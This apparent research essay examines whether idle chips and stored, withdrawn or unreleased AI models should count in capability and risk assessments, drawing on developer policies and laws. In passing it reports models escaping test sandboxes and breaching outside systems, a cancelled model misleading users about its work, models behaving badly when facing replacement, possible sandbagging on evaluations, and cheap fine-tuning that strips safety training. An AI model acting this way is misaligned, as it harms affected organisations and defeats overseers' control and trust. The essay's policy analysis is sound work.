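The best-known return of a withdrawn model shows how fast a company can reopen access, but almost nothing about how fast it can reload a dormant model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked, from ChatGPT. Users complained, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying customers would be able to choose it again, which they could within days. GPT-4o had kept running throughout for software developers, who could still use it through OpenAI's programming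 interface.

Customers went without Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, for about 18 days in 2026 while it was suspended. That is far longer than the 84-second transfer in the example, but Anthropic could have kept the model loaded throughout, so the length of the suspension is no guide to how long a reload would take in an emergency.

The most detailed accounts concern OpenAI's training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution "fairly quickly", then checked each job before letting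 it resume. RL training of the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point. The company wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and the model behaved as intended. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI restarted a large RL run on 28 August, after adding new requirements for training environments. If the hold followed the July incident, it lasted at least ten days and less than two months.

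OpenAI paused training for a shorter time in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that one of the company's agents got out of a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access and queried another company's chatbot. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September and the restart of training and internal use to 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the same restart date but puts the incident on 2 September. The 20 September date fits better, because OpenAI announced the pause in late September.

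| Case | Time out of use | What probably took the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | A few days | A decision to reverse the withdrawal |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | About 18 days | Unclear, but not copying the weights |
| OpenAI's RL training of models for release, summer 2026 | Two weeks | Security work and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, until 28 August 2026 | Ten days to two months | Security work and evidence of safe behaviour |
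| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Up to 11 days | Closing routes to the internet |

The security work makes it hard to separate technical time from decision time in these periods. Engineers had to rebuild isolated environments and install monitoring. But the chips could have run the old jobs in the old environments throughout, and the work was necessary only because OpenAI had decided not to allow that.

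An assessor therefore needs two restoration times for the same model. The first assumes that whoever restores it follows the developer's current safety rules, and the second assumes that they ignore those rules, as a thief or a government in a crisis might. For OpenAI's paused runs, the first was days to weeks and the second was probably hours. A forecast of what OpenAI will do should use the first, while an estimate of what somebody could do with its weights and chips should use the second.

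Safety rules can also slow the return of old models. OpenAI now requires detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. The requirement applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, which is about three more chips in the 16-chip example, a trivial increase. Fitting the detectors may take longer, because a detector built for a new model probably needs further training to work on an older one.

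The chips may have stayed in use during these pauses. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Business Standard reports that it used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. The agents found one in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. A paused run can therefore free very few chips, and an assessor who counts its chips as idle may be including some that are being used for the repairs.

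### Why developers keep old weights

Storing a model is so much cheaper than running it that a developer has little financial reason to delete one. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the example model loaded on 16 chips costs about $280,000 a year, even if nobody uses it. Storing one copy costs about $250 a year.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in line with their number. Keeping the weights lets it make retired models available again, which it says it hopes to do at some point in *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models.

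Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving its models. Some users prefer particular old models, and researchers want to compare them with new ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models also behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make such behaviour less likely. Its most speculative reason is that retirement might matter morally to the models themselves. These reasons have little to do with holding capability in reserve, but the promise is strong evidence that the weights still exist, so an assessor should count every model it covers as restorable.

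The promise does not mention intermediate checkpoints, or finished models that Anthropic never released and hardly used. Anthropic also doesn't promise to keep old serving software working, though it would presumably keep at least the small files that the weights need. The promise is for the company's lifetime, and it does not settle who would control the weights after a bankruptcy or a takeover.

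A retired model may still be available to users. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process under its new commitments. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying users of its chat service could still use the model, and that software developers could get access on request. Opus 3 was therefore neither withdrawn nor dormant by the definitions used here. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model, so other retired Claude models may be much harder for outsiders to reach.

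A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wondered why cost should force developers to retire models, when OpenAI seemed to offer about a hundred through its API. OpenAI may be able to do this because little-used models can share chips, as in Alibaba's system for assigning chips on request. As such sharing improves, developers may keep more old models available, and the line between stored and running models will get less clear.

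A developer that preserves its models also has to protect every stored copy from theft for years, including copies that bring in no revenue and that few employees think about. Deleting a model would remove that burden but destroy evidence that researchers might need after an accident.

### When an old model adds nothing

What a stored model adds depends on what its holder could use instead. A leading developer could use its own newest model, while a small company or a thief could use the best model anyone can download.

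Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had put the lag at about a year. If the lag is still in that range, then after three to twelve months a leading model offers an outsider little more than open-weight models do. Both estimates predate the models released in 2026, and the gap may have changed since. They also describe general ability, so an open-weight model that has caught up on average may still be behind in a particular field.

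Opus 3 came out in March 2024 and Anthropic retired it 22 months later, which is much longer than either lag. Stealing its weights would probably add little to what a criminal could already download. Stealing a model that a developer finished last month and never released could add more, because open-weight models may not match it for some time.

In a few cases, an old model could add more than its age suggests. Its developer may have trained it on secret data, for instance in biology, that was not used to train any public model. It may also run on cheap chips that could not hold a newer model. And a version saved before safety training may answer requests that every public version from the same company refuses. This last advantage is limited, because further training can remove refusals from any model whose weights are available. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi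 et al., 2023) showed that ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Gains from later work

A stored model's weights stay the same, but people may learn to get more out of them. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's best performance. A test result from when a developer stored a model shows what the methods available then could get from it.

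The early studies found very large gains without any change to the model's weights. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved about 18 percent of the school mathematics problems on the GSM8K test when it had to answer directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) raised the score to about 57 percent by giving the model a few worked solutions as examples, so that it wrote out its steps. Wang and colleagues then raised it to about 74 percent by having the same model try each problem many times and taking the most common answer.

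Tools produced similar gains. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, editing and testing code. The model fixed about 12.5 percent of the bugs in a benchmark of real software projects, compared with 1.3 percent when it saw only selected files and had to propose a fix immediately.

| Model | Test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | School mathematics | 18% | 57% | Worked examples in the prompt |
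| PaLM | School mathematics | 57% | 74% | Many attempts and a vote |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Software faults | 1.3% | 12.5% | Tools for working on code |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Competition mathematics | 16% | Over 70% | Reinforcement learning |

The last row is the most relevant to stored weights, because it involves a model that had finished only the first stage of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, applied RL to it and described the result in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On the 2024 problems from a hard American school competition, the share it solved on the first attempt rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. By DeepSeek's account, this took 512 chips about 198 hours (just over a week), or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. That is about 4 percent of the 2.8 million or so chip-hours it had taken to train and finish the ordinary version of the underlying model.

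In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) tried to put many such improvements on one scale by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the methods they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, while adapting the model typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. By that measure, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform some tasks like one trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even though the compute counted toward that threshold would hardly change.

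Not every stored model would gain this much. The fivefold figure comes from a review of other people's results and applies to particular tasks. The gains also overlap, since a model that has learned to reason step by step gets little from a prompt that asks it to. Recent models have already had extensive RL and come with tools, so the methods of 2022 would add much less to them. The fair allowance for a stored model is the gain from methods discovered since it was stored, which is close to zero for a model stored last week.

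Later methods can make a stored model more capable, though it will seldom overtake new models because the same methods usually improve them too. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, a model that was safely below that level when its owner stored it could cross it years later. An assessor should retest stored models when a major new method appears rather than reuse the original result.

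Even a recent test can miss much of what a model can do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi reviews OpenAI's safety report on two models from November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's biology tests for the "High" risk level, and slightly better overall on those for the more serious "Critical" level. Two outside evaluators tested the same model. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. OpenAI also reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that it held back. There are other possible explanations, since the evaluators used different tests. Whatever the cause, it's safer to treat a stored model's last score as a minimum.

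Improving old models may also come to take less staff time. In one of the tests in OpenAI's report, a model has to improve an already trained language model on a given task, using a fixed amount of time and compute. Based on this and other tests, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. If such models become good at this work, a developer could use one to upgrade old checkpoints that no employee would have had time for.

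### The base of GPT-6.1 Astra

DeepSeek's result depended on having a copy from the right point in training. Developers usually train a large model in stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by teaching a network to predict text and other data. Later stages, including RL, turn the base model into a product that follows instructions and uses tools. A developer that dislikes the product can go back to the base model and repeat only the later stages.

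OpenAI seems to be planning this with a model it never released. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, but Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that it failed to meet the company's safety standards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, citing an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done and occasionally carried on without asking, even using outside services when that could be risky. OpenAI was investigating the causes and hoped to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model.

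The base model of GPT-6.1 Astra is worth a great deal because OpenAI has already done the pre-training, though an inventory of finished products would list the model as cancelled and might give it no value. If the later stages of training took 4 percent as much compute as the earlier ones, as with DeepSeek, reusing the base would save nearly all the compute needed for a new model. The saving at OpenAI is probably smaller, since leading developers now do far more RL than DeepSeek did then. If the earlier and later stages took equal compute, the saving would be half.

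Reuse is worthwhile only if the fault came from the later stages. That is plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, because RL can teach a model to overstate its success if the grading software rewards the claim. If the fault began in pre-training, OpenAI would need an earlier checkpoint or a new base model. A developer that keeps several checkpoints can find where the fault began by training further from each and comparing the results, which is one reason to store copies that look redundant.

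OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether the two share a base model. The short interval is consistent with reuse, but OpenAI could equally have been developing both at once. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is weak evidence of common ancestry because many models overstate what they have done.

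Which model GPT-6.2 was built from hardly matters for an estimate made in late September 2026. OpenAI had a strong base model, had said it hoped to use it, and had more than enough chips to train it further. A count for that week could leave out the base model because it still needed training, but a count for the following six months should have included it, whether or not OpenAI's own risk reports did. Neither count should have listed the finished GPT-6.1 Astra and its base as separate additions, because both contain the same pre-training and a developer would normally continue from only one of them.

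## Which models do developers and governments include in their risk assessments?

Developers' risk policies and the laws on the same risks cover public models well, models in internal use partly, and stored models mainly through rules against theft. Most of the rules apply when somebody gains access to a model, since that is when misuse usually becomes possible. They tend not to cover a model that nobody runs, even if its owner could build on it within weeks, as OpenAI may have done with the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

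### The policies and the laws

Three leading developers publish policies on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at "Critical" could open new routes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical" levels for severe risks and lower "tracked" levels for significant ones.

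The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, draws most of its terms from the California law.

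| Rules | Public | Used only by staff | Suspended or withdrawn | Finished but unused | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Only if certain risks are much higher than in earlier reports | Not required once all use has ended | Not required | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Yes, if a new threshold is plausible | Major new agents, and any model at Critical | Not specified | At Critical, while in development | Only as models in development |
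| Google DeepMind | Yes | High-risk uses, above certain thresholds | Not specified | Security for the weights, above certain thresholds | Yes, as versions of one model |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Mainly models meant for the market | Security continues | Security continues | Lighter tests during development |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, for large developers | Not named, but "storage" is a source of risk | Protection of unreleased weights | Not named |

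A company may still consider a risk that its own policy leaves out. OpenAI, for instance, has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This is the company's public summary under the EU Code, and OpenAI (2026) says it also explains how the company meets California's law.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every model that is public on the report's "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic has officially retired Claude Opus 3, but the reports should still include it because paying users can reach it. A report can omit a model that customers cannot reach on the coverage date, unless the model meets the stricter test for internal models. If coverage dates fell at random, a suspension of about 18 days, the length of Claude Fable 5's, would have a 10 to 20 percent chance of including one. Omitting a suspended model would usually make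 little practical difference, because Anthropic would probably have analysed it before its release.

Anthropic must include an internal model only if it has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated AI research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. The test does not cover chemical and biological weapons, so a report could leave out an internal model that is far better at biology than any public one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quotes a broader clause from February 2026 that covered internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models.

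There is a reasonable case for the narrower test as long as the weights stay inside the company. Only employees can then use an internal model, and a biological attack by a lone amateur becomes more likely when many people have access.

Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. Its safety reviews once focused on public launches, and Google DeepMind (2025) extended them to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The 2026 version refers to "high-risk" rather than large-scale internal use, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. This seems the better criterion, because one model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands of copies summarising documents.

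Google DeepMind treats checkpoints from the same foundational training run as versions of one model. The European Commission's guidelines are similar and treat the start of the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life. Under either rule, GPT-6.1 Astra and anything OpenAI later built from its base would be one model with several versions. This avoids counting the same pre-training twice, but an assessor who looked only at the version on sale could miss the strongest one.

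### What starts a new assessment

| Rules | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months pass; a significantly more capable model becomes public; Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, which starts a 30-day deadline |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold; conditions change, for example because OpenAI plans to publish the weights |
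| Google DeepMind | First release outside the company; a later version has materially greater capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | The model is about to enter the market; development reaches a chosen point; earlier reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model; every three months, by default, a summary to the state of any assessments of internal use |

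Reloading an old model isn't a trigger in any of these rules. Better elicitation could make the same weights more dangerous, but it is only an indirect trigger. It could undermine the reasons a European assessment gave for accepting a risk, or appear in Anthropic's next regular report if the model is still public.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 from May 2025, dealt with this more directly. It applied its preliminary tests to both new and existing models, and required a full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, even if nobody had trained the model further. The six-month period was a rough substitute for measuring the total effect of those improvements, which Anthropic had no way to estimate, but it could still catch an old model that had become more capable.

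Most triggers also depend on the developer's own judgement. Anthropic's 30 days start when the company decides that an internal model is riskier, which could be well after the model was first able to do harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes OpenAI's attention to misaligned models in internal use but objects that the company doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

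### Why stored weights still count for theft

Anthropic (2023) distinguished two classes of risk in the first version of its policy. Deployment risks come from using a model. Containment risks arise "from merely possessing a powerful AI model", for example because a thief could use it to make a weapon of mass destruction. The policy therefore listed security measures that Anthropic had to have in place before storing a model's weights, even if it never released the model.

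A stolen copy of a model's weights is more dangerous than access through a public service, where separate programs can block harmful requests and staff can close accounts. Google DeepMind says that someone with the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but not many.

Storage makes theft less likely. A model that serves customers is in the memory of many machines, which many programs and some employees need to access, while a single offline copy can be kept in a locked room. An assessor should therefore lower the probability of theft for a well-guarded stored model, but not the estimate of what a thief could do with it. If a developer keeps ten old models in one archive, a single break-in could expose all of them. The damage would probably depend mainly on the most capable one, so the number of stored models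 is a poor measure of the risk.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to the research organisation RAND's security levels, which range from 1 to 5. For models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks at a severe scale, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It reserves level 4 for models that could replace any of its AI research teams. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need about level 4 earlier, for models that can replace the scarce experts who could develop new biological weapons.

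It is debatable whether a stored model should count for less when outsiders already have an equally good one. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if an open-weight model is more capable. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model if less protected public models have much the same capabilities. In 2023 Anthropic rejected such comparisons with other companies' language models because they could set off a race to the bottom. Under its current policy, Anthropic allows comparisons but promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

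When assessing the risk of a model being stolen, it makes sense to compare it only with open-weight models. If an equally capable model is available only through a service with safeguards, a thief still gains a version without them. But even a comparison with open-weight models cannot show that the total risk is acceptable, because if five developers each publish an equally dangerous model, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk beyond that of the other four.

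### Deleting weights as a safeguard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a last resort for a model that needed stronger protection than Anthropic could provide. The first step was an interim measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network built for that purpose. If no interim measure was good enough, the response depended on the problem:

- If the danger came from customers' use, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until it had better safeguards.
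- If the danger came from theft, Anthropic promised, "we will delete model weights."

The policy treated withdrawing a model as enough to stop misuse by customers but useless against theft. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw or delete a model, and there is no public record of it deleting one under this rule.

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The current version does not include the promise to delete. It still commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections and to describing the security of each model that a Risk Report covers. Anthropic also promises to delay developing or deploying highly capable models in some circumstances. A delay can prevent the creation of a more dangerous model, but it does not protect weights that are already stored.

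From late 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic was bound by both its promise to delete weights it couldn't protect and its newer promise to preserve released models for the life of the company. A serious security failure could have forced it to break one of them. The February 2026 policy rewrite removed the conflict, but Anthropic gave a different reason for the change, arguing that if careful developers stopped on their own, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

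Deleting a model's weights discards the results of expensive training and achieves nothing if a thief already has a copy. A company that had promised to delete weights it could not protect would also be tempted to conclude that its security was just good enough. But without that promise, Anthropic's policy has no stated end point for such weights, whereas the EU Code's security duties last until the developer securely deletes the weights or publishes them.

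### How the rules fit the events of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved models still in testing or internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access and developed new tests. The old tests might have satisfied a rule that required an assessment only before public release, and that assessment would have come too late for the employees already using the model.

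The break-in at Hugging Face, also in July, happened during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model that accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, but requires them during development only for models at the Critical level. A model could therefore do real damage in a test before the stricter rule applied.

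In August OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be at the Critical level, and said this was separate from the break-in. By then it was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training and, according to eWeek, preparing a new version of the framework. This suggests OpenAI no longer considered a rule based mainly on deployment sufficient.

Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Under its current policy, Anthropic could omit the internal model from a Risk Report if it judged the model no riskier than those in an earlier report, even though the model had been involved in a breach. An incident involving a weaker model can still be important because it may expose a fault in the test environment that a stronger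 model would exploit further.

California's incident reporting requirement would probably not cover most such cases. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company during a badly configured test might meet none of these conditions.

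The rules are better suited to the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the release because of how the model behaved, and pre-deployment reviews are meant for that kind of decision. But the decision changed who could use the model and did not change its capabilities. SB 53 still requires a large developer's published framework to cover the security of unreleased weights. If the model was at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

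It is less clear whether the framework's rule for development still applies once the development of such a model ends. OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base, so the base was arguably still in development. If OpenAI had stored the files with no further plans for them, the rule might no longer have applied, although theft would have been just as dangerous. A simple remedy would be to apply the rule for as long as any copy exists.

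The public knew about GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI and the press discussed it. A developer could finish a strong model, decide not to release it and tell nobody. California's law would still require a large developer to manage the risks if employees used the model. If nobody used it, an outside assessor might never learn that the weights existed.

### What a model could become

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to consider what other people could train the model to do. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace tried to measure this for the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as an attacker with considerable expertise and compute, and trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in two dangerous fields.

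For biology, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in a programming environment. They then compared the results with those of other open-weight models and OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's services.

Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level in both fields. It may have raised the best biological capability available from open-weight models, but only slightly. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

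The design also suits stored weights, because a thief could train a stolen model in the same way. It gives a better estimate than testing the product as customers see it. But the estimate may be too low if real attackers are more capable than the one the researchers imitate, and it reflects the methods of 2025. The owner of a stored model can repeat the test later and improve security if the first estimate was too low, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it.

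Anthropic's older policies took a cheaper approach and added a margin for later improvement. The 2023 version counted a model as dangerous if it could reach a threshold with extra training and other elicitation that cost less than 1 percent of its total training cost. That margin was sensible for prompts, tools and light training, but it would have been too small for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which took about 4 percent.

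Version 2.2 set no fixed percentage. It instructed testers to assume that theft was possible and to use models without safety training, because that training can hide what a model can do. It also called for some headroom in case somebody stole the model in the following months and improved it. This headroom is hard to estimate, as Anthropic acknowledged, and developers don't always apply even the known methods. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a large underestimate low, but an assessor who relies on a score from that period should still check how the developer got it.

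Google DeepMind allows for the possibility that attackers might work harder at elicitation than its own testers, except in AI research. It doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it also uses its own progress as evidence. This assumption seems fair for most thieves, but it would be less convincing for a rival developer or a government with a large supply of chips.

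Running a full worst-case study on every old model would be wasteful. A developer could first compare each stored model with the best open-weight model in the relevant fields, then run the full study only on those that perform better. Models trained on secret biological data should probably get the full study anyway, since general benchmarks may not measure what they learned from that data.

### What public rankings leave out

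Public rankings mostly show models that outsiders can test, so the top model is the best public one. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra by late September 2026, but its best public model was the apparently weaker GPT-6 Astra until 17 November, at least seven weeks later. Anyone using a ranking to estimate what OpenAI could do in October would have relied on an older model.

Counting internal models also changes estimates of how far others are behind. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trail the best public models by three months. If the best internal models are another two months ahead, open-weight models would be five months behind them. Stealing an unreleased model would therefore be worth more than the public gap suggests.

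A constant delay between finishing and releasing models makes the frontier look less advanced than it is, but only a changing delay distorts its apparent rate of progress. If internal models improve by 12 points a year on some test, and the delay lengthens from two months to five during that year, the best public score rises by only 9 points. Progress would seem to have slowed by a quarter, although developers had only become slower to release their models. The public score would jump if they shortened the delay again.

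Adding unreleased models to the same ranking would cause other problems, because developers choose which results to disclose and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. It would be better to estimate the internal frontier separately, as a range, using release delays and any outside tests of unreleased models. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the low end of that range in October 2026 would have been roughly GPT-6 Astra's score, since OpenAI could still run the older model.

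## Should idle chips and stored models count at all?

A capability assessment should include most idle chips and some stored models, listed separately from those in use. The arguments against counting them justify excluding certain assets, and they also limit what a large idle total can show. In 2026, Nvidia's chief executive cited China's unused capacity as a reason to let the company sell chips there, and critics replied that the total meant much less than he claimed.

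### The case for counting

The argument has four premises:

1. The asset exists and works, or somebody could repair it.
2. Its owner could use it within the period that the assessment covers.
3. Outsiders might not notice the preparations.
4. Missing the asset would cost more than including it by mistake.

An asset that is beyond repair or can't be ready in time adds no capability. The other two premises concern how much it matters if the assessor gets this wrong. For an assessment of the next three months, four typical assets do very differently:

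| Premise | Chip in a warehouse | Broken chip | Withdrawn public model | Unreleased strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists and works | Probably, though old stock needs testing | Exists but doesn't work | Yes, unless the developer deleted it | Yes |
| Usable in three months | If a powered site is ready | With spare parts and skilled staff | Yes | Yes |
| Preparations could go unseen | Partly, since deliveries and power use leave traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
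| Missing it costs more | Usually | Rarely | Only if it can do something newer models can't | Yes |
| Include it? | If the site is ready | Usually not | Seldom | Yes |

Whether a broken chip counts depends partly on who owns it. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily engineers outside Nvidia can repair its hardware. A fault that takes a day to fix in Texas could therefore permanently disable a smuggled chip.

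Even establishing that chips exist can be difficult. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip supply chain, has long seen more AI chips leave factories than it can find in data centres outside China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) attribute the gap to smuggling and say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 1.4 million H100e at the ratio of power to chips that Epoch AI used for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for chips smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, now accepts that some chips were diverted, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*.

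A chip that is missing from every known data centre may have been smuggled, but it may also be in a warehouse, as some of Amazon's are. An analyst who assumes that all chips go straight into use will mistake some stored chips for smuggled ones.

The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, citing Reuters, reports that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter mainland China from Hong Kong. These are a clear case of chips that exist but are not in use. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment equals a third of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated were inside China. An estimate of what China could run in November 2026 should leave these chips out, but an estimate for the end of 2027 should list them, because Beijing could reverse its decision in a day.

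*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters, where heavy power use is normal. It predicts that the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. This is a forecast of what a Chinese planner might do, and the paper gives no example of a hidden cluster.

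Hiding a model is much easier than hiding chips. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Satellite images and power records can't show that a developer has such a model.

### Does China already have enough?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his case that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It went roughly like this:

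- Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, of a kind that is abundant in China.
- Where Chinese chips are weaker, China can use four or ten times as many, because it has plenty of energy and fully powered data centres that are empty.
- China has therefore already passed the threshold for the dangers that worry supporters of export controls.
- Refusing to sell it chips gives up a huge market and pushes its developers towards Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer.

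Huang said the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, so he was not claiming that China is ahead. Epoch AI's country estimates imply a far lower ratio of about seven to one. Huang also has an obvious interest in the outcome. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and was still defending sales to China before Congress in December.

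The empty data centres don't count as idle compute, because they have no chips in them. Huang's argument therefore depends on how many chips China can get. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in its record year. Huawei's shipments have grown fast, but from a much lower level than Huang described. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in JawaPos' *Huang Peringatkan AS agar Tak Remehkan Tiongkok dalam Persaingan AI dan Cip* (2026).

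Estimates of future supply are also unfavourable to him. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, an assumption it considered very aggressive. Even then, it estimated that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI puts the share at around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory.

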